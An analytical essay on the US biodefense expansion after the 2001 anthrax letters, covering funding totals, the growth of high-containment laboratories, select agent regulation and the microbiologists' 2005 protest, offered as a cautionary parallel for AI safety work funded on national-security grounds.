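# The US biodefense expansion after 2001 as a warning for security-funded AI safety

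## The anthrax letters and the argument built on them

Biodefense is government-funded work to detect, prevent or treat disease caused by the deliberate release of a pathogen or toxin. The United States expanded this work many times over after the fall of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and sickened 17 others. New laboratories opened, and many more scientists began to handle the organisms the government feared. Critics say the expansion increased the danger it was meant to reduce. Defenders answer that it bought medicines and capacity the country lacked. The dispute is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) safety, because part of the case for funding that work now rests on threats to national security, and biodefense is one example of what such funding does.

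Investigators recovered two envelopes from the first mailing, postmarked September 18, 2001, a week after the September 11 attacks. They were addressed to the New York Post and NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw, both in New York City. Two more, from a second mailing postmarked October 9, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least one other envelope apparently reached a media company in Boca Raton, Florida, but was never found. A photo editor there was the first to die, on October 5.

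*Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reports 22 cases. Eleven people inhaled the spores, and five of them died. The other eleven had the milder skin form and survived. Twelve of the 22 were mail handlers. Investigators had not expected a sealed envelope to endanger the people who sorted it, but two postal workers in Washington died. A hospital worker in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut also died, and investigators never established how the spores reached them.

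About 32,000 people started antibiotics, and health officials recommended the full 60-day course for about 10,300 of them. Jernigan and colleagues judged that the drugs almost certainly prevented disease among Senate staff. Doctors already had these antibiotics in 2001, so they were not a result of the expansion that followed. The clean-up took far longer than the medical response. Spores had contaminated 35 postal facilities and commercial mailrooms, along with seven of the 26 buildings that officials tested on Capitol Hill. The main Washington mail center stayed shut for more than two years, and the one near Trenton, New Jersey, for more than three.

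The anthrax letters killed only five people but redirected a great deal of public money, partly because the country had detected the attack so poorly. Leonard Cole, a Rutgers University scholar of bioterrorism, reviewed the episode and its aftermath about ten years later for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. He noted that nine people had already contracted anthrax by the time a laboratory confirmed the first case on October 4, and that faulty diagnoses or tests had missed it.

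### The argument in six premises

Laid out in order, the case against the expansion has five premises, and a sixth carries it over to AI.

1. Fear of bioterrorism released a surge of public money.
2. The money multiplied the laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and the people with access to them.
3. More laboratories and more people meant a higher risk of accidents, and a higher insider risk: the chance that someone with authorized access steals, releases or misuses the material.
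4. Some of the research created dangers that had not existed before.
5. The benefits did not clearly outweigh these added risks.
6. AI safety funding that rests on security grounds would work the same way.

Budgets and laboratory counts can settle the claims about money and growth, at least in principle. The claim about accidents and insiders is about probability, and it could fail if the risk per person or laboratory fell enough to offset the growth in their numbers. Suppose each of N people with access has the same small chance p of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p as long as that product is small. Doubling the number of people therefore roughly doubles the risk, unless p falls. Screening and supervision can lower p, but they would have to cut it to a tenth to cancel a tenfold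 rise in N. The same calculation applies to accidents if N is the number of laboratories and p is each laboratory's chance of an accident in a given year.

Cole, who on the whole defends the expansion, accepts this reasoning for accidents and calls the claim statistically unassailable, assuming that operational security stays the same. The claim depends heavily on that assumption. Congress tightened the rules on access in 2001 and 2002, so p probably changed, but nobody seems to have measured by how much in the early years. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report on the growth of these laboratories by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, noted that no one had evaluated the effectiveness of the staff reliability programs introduced after 2001.

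Weighing benefits against risks also depends on the likelihood of an attack. A vaccine against an attack that never comes is worth only its side benefits. William Clark, an emeritus professor of immunology whom Cole quotes, thought it almost inconceivable that any known terrorist organization could develop a biological weapon capable of mass casualties in the United States. But in December 2008, a commission that Congress had chartered concluded that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction within five years, and most likely a biological one. The five years passed without a mass-casualty biological attack, which counts against the forecast but is weak evidence about the odds over a longer period. The first four premises do not depend on whether Clark or the commission was right, because a country can face a real threat and still make itself less safe by the way it prepares.

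### Biosafety levels, select agents and countermeasures

US guidelines define four biosafety levels (BSL), each a combination of practices, safety equipment and building design. BSL-1 covers agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults. BSL-2 covers agents associated with human disease that spread by routes such as cuts or contact with mucous membranes. BSL-3 covers agents, such as the anthrax bacterium, that may cause serious or lethal infection and can spread through the air. It requires controlled access and inward airflow. BSL-4 covers exotic agents with a high risk of life-threatening disease, such as the Ebola virus. It also requires an isolated zone or separate building, and either sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply. A "high-containment laboratory" is one at BSL-3 or BSL-4.

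GAO points out that biosafety levels apply to the work and not to the building, so routine diagnostic work with the anthrax bacterium calls for BSL-2 and riskier work with the same organism calls for BSL-3. The levels are also advisory. The foreword to *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the standard manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes the text as a set of recommended best practices and not a regulatory document. A laboratory can therefore be labeled BSL-3 without a federal license, and Cole observes that some BSL-3 laboratories lack safeguards that others have.

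The legally binding rules come from a separate system. A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a federal list, and anyone who possesses, uses or transfers one must register with the government. The list covers 63 agents and toxins, and 230 institutions were registered in 2024, according to a fact sheet from the Federal Select Agent Program (2025), which runs the system. Congress ordered the list in 1996, the year after the arrest of a microbiologist who had bought plague bacteria under false pretenses. After the anthrax letters, Congress set criteria for barring certain people from access in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, and in a 2002 act it told the health and agriculture departments to strengthen oversight. Each person who works with select agents now needs an access approval, which follows an FBI security check.

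The anthrax letters led to both the biodefense expansion and much of the regulation meant to contain it. But the select agent registry does not cover all high-containment work. GAO lists agents that biosafety guidelines recommend handling at BSL-3 but that are not select agents.

The Federal Select Agent Program reports no confirmed theft from a registered institution since 2003, no deaths among laboratory workers, and no reported illness in the general public from regulated work. The program is describing the field it regulates, but its claims are specific and critics have to address them. They usually reply that the feared event is rare and very large, so two decades without one would be expected whether or not the risk is serious.

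The official reason for building high-containment laboratories was to develop countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests against biological threats. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the main federal funder of this research, told GAO that it needed the laboratories for its countermeasure work. Researchers generally have to handle a pathogen to find out whether a drug stops it, so a program to buy more medicines also puts more people in contact with pathogens.

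### Securitization

The first premise describes what political scientists call securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the central text of the Copenhagen School. They argue that calling something a security issue is itself an act, like betting, making a promise or naming a ship (quoted in E-International Relations). In a later definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), Buzan and Wæver refer to a shared understanding within a political community "to treat something as an existential threat to a valued referent object".

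In securitization, a securitizing actor, usually someone with authority, declares a threat to a referent object, the thing whose survival is at stake. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor can take exceptional measures outside normal politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives a state's sovereignty, an industry, a religious community and a local species as examples of referent objects. After 2001 the actors were officials, legislators and some scientists, the referent object was the American population, and the audience was Congress and the public.

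It is less clear whether the measures were exceptional. New laws on who may handle a pathogen look like a departure from normal politics, but the funding looks less like one. Congress approved it, and GAO describes agencies deciding separately, over several budget cycles, how much laboratory space each needed. The process was ordinary but unusually fast. *Securitisation and the Construction of Security* (McDonald 2008) criticizes securitization theory for concentrating on the speech of dominant actors and on the moment of intervention. That criticism fits here because the expansion ran for a decade through routine appropriations and had no single such moment.

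A refinement of the theory fits better. *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern* (Kelle and Dando, 2026) separates "threatification", in which an actor presents a danger as immediate, from "riskification", in which the danger appears diffuse or less urgent and the response is milder. Kelle and Dando apply the distinction to US debates over dual-use research, which is done for benefit but could be used by others to cause harm. They argue that riskification prevailed in the years after the letters, and that life scientists largely governed their own work. If that is right, the United States responded to the prospect of a terrorist attack with money and urgency, but to the hazards of its own research mostly with guidance, apart from the law on access to select agents. Critics of the expansion are in effect objecting to that difference.

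### Who makes which part of the argument

GAO supplies the strongest official support for the premises about growth and risk. It traced the expansion to the demand for countermeasures after the letters and found that no agency was responsible for determining its combined risk. From four incidents, it concluded that accidents are rare but do happen and that insiders can pose a risk. It recommended a single body to work out how much capacity the country needed, but did not say the expansion was a mistake.

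The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, came closer to the critics' view in March 2009. In a passage that the Federation of American Scientists published, it wrote that high-containment laboratories might improve responses to an attack but could also raise the risk of one, as "a potential source of materials or training". The federation added that the anthrax letters themselves apparently came from a US military biodefense laboratory, which is awkward for the government and gives the critics' case much of its force. But the letters were sent before the expansion, so they are weaker evidence against it than they first appear. They show that an insider can carry out such an attack, but not that the expansion made one more likely.

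Cole considers five common criticisms of the biodefense expansion. Two concern the growth in laboratories and staff, and the others are that biodefense took money from other health research, that agencies wasted money, and that officials exaggerated the threat. He partly accepts most of them but calls the claim that the country became less safe "overwrought", because the expansion also produced new countermeasures and detection technology, and later security measures reduced some of the risk. His five criticisms leave out the new dangers that research can create. Oddly, he counts the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions, among the benefits, though someone worried about dual-use research might count it as a danger.

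Kelle and Dando recall an earlier review by Dando, which found that practically all the twentieth century's advances in bacteriology, virology and related fields had ended up in offensive weapons programs. Moront (2025), writing for the Hoover Institution, doubts that anyone can make research on dangerous pathogens safe enough for its benefits to outweigh its risks. Moront points to the US nuclear weapons program, which had trouble despite an extraordinary focus on safety.

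The biodefense critics worry about insiders whom the defense program has trained and equipped, but no one appears to have published a version of their argument about AI. Writers on AI risk know the anthrax case but use it for other purposes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites the letters as a precedent for biological attack and warns that AI could let people with less specialized knowledge carry out similar attacks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) lists them among the events that prompted national and international rules for managing biological risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead uses the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, and argues that AI would let such groups do what only states could do before. In all three papers, the danger comes from outsiders whom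 technology has made more capable.

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos may be the AI equivalent of the letters, a shock that moves policy. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how the model, which could find and exploit weaknesses in critical software, pushed AI-enabled cyberattacks to the top of the US AI policy agenda. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, wants governments to build "biosecurity assurance infrastructure" before a model causes a similar surprise in biology. A critic of the post-2001 expansion would ask who would staff that infrastructure and what dangerous capabilities they would need to have in order to test for them.

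## How fear of bioterrorism became a budget

American officials worried about biological attack well before the anthrax letters. One reason was Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 with sarin, a nerve agent. Another was that the Soviet collapse had left scientists from a secret biological weapons program short of work, and Washington feared that hostile governments or terrorists would hire them. In June 2001, three months before the letters, former senior officials played members of the National Security Council in an exercise called Dark Winter. They faced a fictional smallpox attack and ran short of vaccine.

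This worry produced only small programs. According to *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*, a review of hospital preparedness, about 120 of the largest US cities had received tens of millions of federal dollars a year since the mid-1990s for training, exercises and equipment. NIAID paid for 36 biodefense research projects in 1997 and 95 in 2001, when the total cost was $27 million. Ari Schuler, an analyst at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Biosecurity, put all civilian biodefense spending in fiscal year (FY) 2001 at $414 million. That year ended on September 30, 2001, five days before the first anthrax death, so the figure is close to a true baseline.

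Peter Bergen, a national security analyst writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), draws a different lesson from the Tokyo subway attack. Aum had recruited scientists and collected hundreds of millions of dollars, yet it killed only 13 people in a crowded, enclosed space. Bergen thinks Bush administration officials might have been more skeptical about a large-scale attack if they had known this history better. That evidence was available in 2001, but it was unlikely to persuade officials after anthrax spores arrived in the Capitol's mail.

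### From the letters to the appropriations

The 2001 anthrax letters carried the phrases "Death to America" and "Allah is great". Bergen argues that the letters shaped President Bush's view of the threat because they seemed to show terrorists already using biological weapons inside the country. Vice President Dick Cheney began traveling with a full biohazard suit. The FBI later attributed the letters to a government scientist, but by then Congress had been funding the response for years.

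The first large sum came on January 10, 2002, when Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism appropriation, of which $1.1 billion went to preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, adds that federal preparedness spending was already rising, so the anthrax letters accelerated an existing trend. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, usually called the Bioterrorism Act, followed in June. It tightened the select agent rules and authorized about $4.6 billion, mostly for stockpiles of medicines and vaccines and for the security of water systems. Congress still had to appropriate that money year by year, so adding the act's total to the yearly appropriations counts some dollars twice.

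Research money was allocated separately, as NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) describes. The administration had already decided that some agency would receive a large new sum for biodefense research. The candidates were the Defense Department, what became the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NIAID's parent agency. NIH received the money, and about $1.5 billion in new funding reached NIAID in FY2003. Starting in February 2002, NIAID convened expert panels that helped it write a strategic plan and two research agendas. One covered Category A agents, the gravest threats, such as those that cause smallpox, anthrax, botulism and plague. The other covered Categories B and C, whose agents are harder to deploy or less likely to cause widespread harm.

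On this account, the government settled on a large sum before the scientists had worked out how to spend it. Bush also sent Congress his FY2003 budget in February 2002, so the panels can hardly have determined its size. That fits the first premise of the critics' case, but it doesn't show that the money was wasted, since an agency can receive too much money for a bad reason and still spend it well.

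Buying the resulting medicines required another program. Drug companies had little reason to develop a treatment for a disease that almost nobody gets, because the government would be the only large customer and might never place an order. In his January 2003 State of the Union address, Bush proposed about $6 billion for vaccines and treatments. This became Project BioShield, a fund that promised companies a buyer. Congress appropriated $5.593 billion for it in FY2004, and Bush signed the law authorizing the program in July 2004. Agres reported in *Companies On the Fence About Biodefense* that the law allowed $5.6 billion of purchases over ten years, but that most companies held back and waited for better terms.

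*Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) reports that the government moved about $2 billion, more than a third of the total, out of the fund. Most of that went to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, a health department office that pays for late-stage drug development, and smaller amounts went to NIAID and to pandemic influenza. As a result, a program that Congress created to guarantee a market paid for a good deal of research. The government also cancelled the largest contract, $879 million for a new anthrax vaccine, and recovered nearly all of the money.

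### How much money, and why the counts disagree

Schuler estimated civilian biodefense spending at $7.6 billion in FY2005, about 18 times the FY2001 figure. The FY2005 total includes $2.5 billion for BioShield, which Congress provided in one year for use over several. Without it, the increase is about twelvefold. Spending in FY2001 was also so low that even a modest program would have produced a large multiple.

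The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) starts from a much higher base than Schuler's count. It gives $1.33 billion for FY2001 and $9.5 billion for FY2005, a sevenfold rise, or roughly fivefold without BioShield. The center included military protection, such as detectors and protective equipment for troops, and money for the Postal Service. Subtracting the Defense Department's $734 million and the Postal Service's $175 million from the FY2001 total leaves $418 million, almost exactly Schuler's figure. Part of that match must be luck, because Schuler also counted some Defense Department programs.

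By either count, spending rose at least fivefold in four years. The counts differ on whether protecting soldiers and cleaning up the mail belong in the same total as hospital grants. Schuler's count is better for assessing the claim that fear of terrorism released new civilian money, while the center's is better for comparing what the government spent on defense with what it spent on preventing anyone from acquiring weapons.

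| Count | Figure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Schuler | $414 million in FY2001, $7.6 billion in FY2005 | Civilian programs in seven departments and agencies |
| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | $1.3 billion in FY2001, $9.5 billion in FY2005 | Eleven departments and agencies, with military protection and Postal Service money |
| Sell and Watson | $72.1 billion over FY2001–13, or $78.8 billion with the FY2014 request | Civilian programs in nine departments and agencies |
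| NIAID | $187 million in FY2002, $1.6 billion in FY2004 | One institute's biodefense research |

Tara Kirk Sell and Matthew Watson, of the UPMC Center for Health Security, continued the series to which Schuler had contributed. They counted programs devoted to biodefense and programs in which it was a significant goal, but left out funding solely for pandemic influenza, programs that served only troops, and general disaster programs that did not mention biodefense. Their total for FY2001 to FY2005 is $24.4 billion. This is higher than the roughly $22.1 billion in Schuler's earlier figures for the same years, probably because later editions replaced estimates with actual spending.

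After the surge, total biodefense funding in their series, excluding BioShield, stayed between about $5.5 billion and $6.0 billion every year from FY2006 to FY2013. Inflation meant the money bought somewhat less by the end, but the budget did not go back down even though the feared attack did not come. Watson and Watson (2017) note in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* that Presidents Bush and Obama both supported this kind of spending and that it had bipartisan backing in Congress. NIAID's biodefense funding followed a similar pattern, averaging $1.6 billion a year from FY2006 to FY2009 and about $1.3 billion a year after that, compared with less than $50 million in FY2001.

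Individual years in the series are less reliable than the general level of funding. Sell and Watson warn that agencies merged some biodefense programs with other budget lines, which made funding look higher than it was. For example, training money for the National Guard's civil support teams jumps from $38 million in FY2012 to $164 million in FY2013 because the Pentagon moved other response forces into the same line. The apparent increase in FY2014, to a total of $6.7 billion, includes a $714 million request to build a single animal-disease laboratory.

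### What the money was for

Sell and Watson also divided the total by purpose. Solely biodefense programs deal only with deliberate biological threats to civilians. They include BioWatch, a network for detecting airborne agents, and research on smallpox and anthrax vaccines. Programs with other goals as well include hospital grants and all of NIAID's biodefense research, because it also pays for basic work on infectious disease and immunity. From FY2001 to FY2013, the solely biodefense programs received about $13.1 billion and the others about $59.1 billion. BioShield received $5.6 billion of the $13.1 billion, and without it the solely biodefense share falls to about a tenth of the total.

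Defenders of the expansion can fairly cite this split when critics say the country spent more than $70 billion on a threat that never materialized, since most of the money also served hospitals, health departments and ordinary infectious disease research. The split is much less helpful for judging whether the expansion was dangerous, because a program's purposes don't show how hazardous it is. BioWatch is solely for biodefense and puts few people in contact with live pathogens, while NIAID, whose research has many goals, paid scientists to work with anthrax and plague.

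The headline total of $78.8 billion is a poor measure of risk. More than $22 billion of it went to state and local health departments, hospital preparedness and the Strategic National Stockpile of medicines, and stockpiling an antibiotic gives nobody access to a pathogen. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* nevertheless cites about $79 billion of investment in "civilian biodefense research". In Sell and Watson's tables, NIAID's biodefense research comes to $17.2 billion over the whole period, and Defense Department research would add several billion more. This research spending, together with spending on laboratory construction, is the part of the budget that bears on the critics' second premise.

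For FY2001 to FY2008, the center attributes $20 billion to biodefense research, including facilities, and $874 million to prevention, which covers cooperative work with former Soviet states, export controls and the select agent programs. Prevention received less than 2 percent of all the bioweapons-related money. The government did not publish the budget of the select agent program at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), so the center guessed from 2002 data that it was about $5 million a year. If the guess is even roughly right, the government was spending hundreds of times more on biodefense research than on that office's oversight of it. Spending is an imperfect measure of oversight, since a rule that every institution must follow costs the government little, but the lack of a published figure suggests that oversight received little attention.

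### The microbiologists' letter

In an open letter to NIH director Elias Zerhouni, published in *Science* on March 4, 2005, 758 microbiologists argued that the agency's focus on biodefense had pulled funds, institutions and researchers away from other bacterial research. The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005) quotes them calling the shift "a misdirection of NIH priorities and a crisis for NIH-supported microbiological research". Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, was the letter's main organizer.

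The signatories compared NIAID grants from 1996 to 2000 with those from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned priority bioweapons agents rose from 33 to 497. Grants on model microorganisms, the harmless species biologists use to study how bacteria work, fell from 490 to 289. Grants on disease-causing microbes outside biodefense fell from 627 to 457.

NIAID answered on March 17 that biodefense money had added to its other funds without reducing them. Its non-biodefense budget grew about 52 percent, from $1.74 billion in FY2000 to $2.65 billion in FY2005, roughly matching growth across the rest of NIH. Biodefense funds also paid for work on tuberculosis, influenza and *Salmonella*, all on its list of more than 50 priority organisms. Grants on anthrax and plague moved from general microbiology funds to the biodefense account, which NIAID said freed money for other grants.

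NIAID also criticized the signatories' method. It correctly objected that the second period was eight months shorter than the first. Measured in grants per year, and assuming that NIAID made awards at an even pace, the decline was about 32 percent rather than 41 percent for model organisms, and about 16 percent rather than 27 percent for other disease-causing microbes. A stronger objection was that the signatories had examined only four of the NIH panels that review applications. Thirty panels were reviewing NIAID's grants in bacterial physiology by 2004, nine more than in 2000, so some of the missing grants had probably moved to panels that the signatories did not check. NIAID also noted that a search for "plague" in grant summaries finds more projects than actually study the plague bacterium. That probably inflated the fifteenfold rise, especially once mentioning plague had become useful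 to applicants.

But NIAID's figures did not address the complaint very directly. Its budget table covers all of the institute's work, including AIDS and allergy research, so the total could grow while basic bacteriology shrank. NIAID did report more grants in bacterial physiology after 2003, but that count appears to include grants paid for with biodefense money, which is what the signatories objected to. NIAID's table of individual research grants offers some support for the complaint. The number of non-biodefense grants peaked at 3,478 in FY2003 and fell about 6 percent, to an estimated 3,280, in FY2005. NIAID attributed the drop to the rising cost of each grant at a time when its budget had flattened.

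*Biodefense spending by the numbers*, Miller's article in *The Scientist*, compared the two sets of data and concluded that they gave "certainly not a clear picture". That still seems right. Part of the dispute was about a hypothetical, since NIAID's main defense was that the $1.5 billion would otherwise have gone to another agency. If so, bacteriologists lost no funding they would have had. But if Congress would have given NIH some of that money without the biodefense label, they may have lost a great deal. Grant data can't show which is true.

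According to The Humanist's *America the Beautiful's Germ Warfare Rash*, the signatures came from about 750 of the 1,143 NIH-funded scientists who studied bacterial diseases, roughly two-thirds. That is impressive as a measure of opinion in the field, but the organizers drew signatories from people who had served on two groups of NIH review panels or had won grants through them, and who had the most to lose from a shift of funds. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reported that 77 of NIH's own scientists then made a similar complaint, which is harder to attribute to competition for outside grants. Zerhouni agreed to meet the organizers.

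Neither side disputed the numbers most relevant to the argument about risk. NIAID's biodefense grants grew from 82 in FY2000 to an estimated 887 in FY2005, or from about 3 percent of its research project grants to 21 percent. Those grants accounted for only $484 million of a biodefense budget of about $1.66 billion, so they understate the activity. When NIAID considered whether researchers were leaving other fields for biodefense, it described the change as an opportunity for experienced scientists and a training ground for new ones. The microbiologists thought the movement damaged their field, but both sides took for granted that the money had drawn people into biodefense.

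### The budget in 2025 and 2026

The counts above all came from outside analysts because the government did not produce a unified biodefense budget. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) was still recommending that the White House produce an integrated request and a five-year plan more than 16 years after the anthrax letters. By then, Watson and Watson had widened the Pittsburgh series from biodefense to "health security", which also covers natural epidemics, major disasters and chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. Nobody can therefore simply extend the old series to the present, and a 2026 total would not be comparable with Sell and Watson's.

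For FY2026, Congress gave NIH $47.2 billion and CDC $9.2 billion, rejecting proposed cuts to both, according to the National Law Review's *FDA's Budget Proposals Seek to Increase User Fees, Advance MAHA Agenda* (2026). The administration's FY2027 request again seeks about $5 billion less for NIH. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that keeps NIH roughly level and takes $1 billion from CDC. The bill raises funding for Project BioShield and the national stockpile but cuts $237 million from hospital preparedness, according to Rock-Torcivia's *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (2026). The FY2014 budget request for the entire hospital preparedness program was $254.5 million, so a cut of this size would probably leave little of it. The Senate committee's version has a larger overall allocation, and the two chambers have to negotiate a compromise.

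If the House's funding levels are enacted, more of the money will go to buying countermeasures and less to the hospitals that would have to use them. This would continue an older pattern. By FY2014, the administration was proposing hospital preparedness funding 46 percent below its FY2006 level and state and local preparedness funding 30 percent below its FY2002 level, while the overall biodefense total held steady.

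Changes at NIAID may matter as much as the appropriations. At a Senate hearing on May 21, 2026, Senator Tammy Baldwin said the institute's acting director had stepped down, and Senator Patty Murray said she had been told that at least eight of its top ten officials were no longer in their roles. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya replied that the staff had moved to other posts as NIAID refocused on infectious disease, allergy and immunology, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH director testifies on staff turnover, funding cuts before Senate committee*. Baldwin also said NIH had made 22 percent fewer new research grants, and blamed a rule requiring it to pay the full cost of multi-year grants upfront. Because that rule reduced the number of new projects even though Congress had not cut the budget, appropriations alone no longer show how much new research the government is starting, including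 in biodefense.

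## More laboratories, more people and no overall count

The new research money paid for buildings as well as grants. The critics' second premise, that it multiplied laboratories and people, is hard to check because no federal agency has ever counted every high-containment laboratory in the country. The closest thing to an official record is a set of figures GAO compiled in 2009 from select agent registrations.

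CDC keeps those registrations for agents that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) keeps them for agents that threaten animals or crops. BSL-3 laboratories registered with CDC rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. University laboratories increased the most, from 120 to 474, while federal laboratories rose from 130 to 395. The number of institutions running these laboratories rose much less, from 150 to 242, so the average per institution rose from fewer than three to between five and six.

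The threefold rise leaves out APHIS, whose count fell slightly from 290 laboratories to 281. APHIS also transferred eight institutions to CDC in 2008 after a rule change, which raised CDC's count without any new construction. The two regulators' combined count still grew to about 2.3 times its size in four years, from 705 laboratories in 2004 to 1,643 in 2008.

The number of people grew much more slowly. CDC's active access approvals rose 24 percent, from 8,335 in 2004 to 10,365 in 2008, with a slight fall in the last year. The approvals also cover maintenance, security and computer staff and people who work only at BSL-2, so fewer scientists than these totals handled pathogens at high containment.

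Insider risk depends on how many people have access, and by CDC's figures that number grew by a quarter in the period with good records. Exposure to accidents more than doubled if accidents follow the number of laboratories, but the increase was modest if they follow the amount of work done, for which approvals are probably the better guide.

| Measure | 2004 | 2008 or early 2009 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
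| Registered BSL-3 laboratories, both regulators | 705 | 1,643 | Not in the annual report |
| Institutions with registered BSL-3 laboratories | 191 | 279 | 181 |
| Institutions with BSL-4 laboratories | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| People with access approval, CDC only | 8,335 | 10,365 | Not comparable |
| People with access approval, both regulators | No count | About 15,300 | 8,902 |

The 2004 and 2008 laboratory figures are sums of GAO's numbers for each regulator. The figure of 15,300 comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009), and the 2024 figures come from the Federal Select Agent Program.

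### Five to seven, or five to fifteen

For most of the previous 50 years, the only BSL-4 laboratories in the country were at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and at CDC in Atlanta. GAO counted five in 2004 and seven in June 2009, after CDC opened another in Atlanta and NIAID opened one in Hamilton, Montana. GAO's table labels these as counts of institutions, but according to its note, six institutions ran the seven laboratories, because CDC had two.

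A GAO official had already given a House subcommittee a much larger figure in October 2007, testifying that BSL-4 laboratories had increased from 5 before the 2001 attacks to 15. The 15 in that testimony, *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), included sites under construction or still in planning, and one major remodeling. GAO disclosed this, but "from 5 to 15" sounds as if ten new laboratories had opened. GAO's 2009 report listed only two that had become operational since 2001.

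The two documents differ even on which laboratories were the original five. In 2007, GAO included a small laboratory on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, which NIH had built for BSL-4 work but was running at BSL-3. The 2009 list replaces it with the University of Texas laboratory in Galveston.

In 2009, seven more BSL-4 projects were on the way: three at Fort Detrick and one each in Manhattan, Kansas; Boston; Galveston; and Richmond, Virginia. One of the Fort Detrick projects would replace the Army's existing laboratory, so GAO expected a total of 13. CDC told GAO that the Richmond laboratory would operate at BSL-3 instead.

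Counting laboratories also ignores their size. One of CDC's two BSL-4 facilities contained two separate BSL-4 laboratories and the other four. GAO thought square footage of working space would be a more meaningful measure, but often could not get it. The Congressional Research Service estimated that existing and planned BSL-4 space had grown twelvefold since 2004. Like the 2007 count, this estimate includes planned space, but it does suggest that "from 5 to 7" understates the expansion the government had started.

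### Many agencies and no plan

Several departments, each with its own reason to build, went to Congress separately, and nobody decided that the country needed a total of 1,643 registered BSL-3 laboratories. The Army began a $683 million expansion at Fort Detrick. The Department of Homeland Security wanted a laboratory that could help identify the source of an attack, and another to replace an aging animal-disease center on Plum Island, New York. The Agriculture Department was building in Iowa and Colorado.

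NIAID spread its money more widely, paying for two national laboratories at BSL-4, in Boston and Galveston, and 13 regional ones at BSL-3, on campuses from Tufts University in Massachusetts to the University of Hawaii. The regional laboratories were supposed to support NIAID's research centers for biodefense and emerging infections, and to help public health agencies in an emergency. Only six were operating when GAO reported in 2009, so the other seven added nothing to the growth up to 2008.

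The states also built laboratories, mostly to test samples rather than to do research. State public health laboratories had 69 BSL-3 laboratories in 2001, 71 in 2002 and 139 in 2003. The near-doubling came just after Congress released the first large preparedness grants. GAO's other BSL-3 series begin in 2004 or later. By March 2009, every state had at least one BSL-3 public health laboratory. These laboratories are a large part of what defenders of the expansion mean by capacity.

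Some universities built high-containment laboratories on their own initiative. The Congressional Research Service cites Minnesota, Purdue and Ohio State, and explains that universities saw such space as a way to compete for federal grants and recruit faculty. Biodefense budgets therefore led to laboratories that no biodefense agency had ordered and that the count of federally funded construction would not include.

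GAO called the initial lack of a strategy understandable, given the emergency. But it complained that more than seven years later it still could not find a government-wide projection of how many laboratories the country needed, where they should be or what they should do.

The Congressional Research Service also noted that laboratories are expensive to run even when they are not fully used, so an agency that has already quadrupled its space may feel pressure to ask for a larger research budget to justify the running costs. If so, the buildings could sustain demand for pathogen research even after the fear that prompted their construction had faded. Biodefense spending stayed level for years after the surge, which fits this account but also fits several other explanations, including a lasting belief in Congress that the threat was real.

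### What the registrations leave out

The figures start in 2004 because institutions did not have to be fully registered until November 12, 2003. Before that, federal rules covered only institutions that sent or received select agents, and an institution could keep its existing stocks without reporting them. So nobody can calculate the change from 2001, which the critics care about most.

The first year of data may also overstate growth. The number of BSL-3 laboratories registered with CDC rose from 415 to 782 between 2004 and 2005, the largest jump in the series. Laboratories take years to build, so some of that increase probably came from institutions completing their paperwork or listing rooms that already existed. Excluding that year, the number rose 74 percent from 2005 to 2008.

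An institution could also define a laboratory as one room or as a suite of rooms, so relabeling could change the count. GAO's own counts differ between documents. Its 2007 testimony put the number of BSL-3 laboratories registered with CDC at 1,042, while its 2009 report gives 1,086 for 2006 and 1,176 for 2007.

Laboratories have to register only if they hold select agents, so the count misses an unknown number of BSL-3 laboratories. CDC officials told GAO that owners often build to BSL-3 standards for future work and then operate at BSL-2 for some time. A 2007 GAO survey found some institutions with high-containment laboratories that had not registered because they held no select agents. GAO did not choose the institutions it contacted at random, and only 41 percent replied, so the survey gives little indication of how many such laboratories exist.

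Officials were more confident about the number of BSL-4 laboratories. CDC reasoned that nobody would pay for such an expensive laboratory without intending to use select agents, so all of them must be registered with it. GAO pointed out that this was an assumption, because a laboratory that used only harmless substitutes or inactivated material would not have to register.

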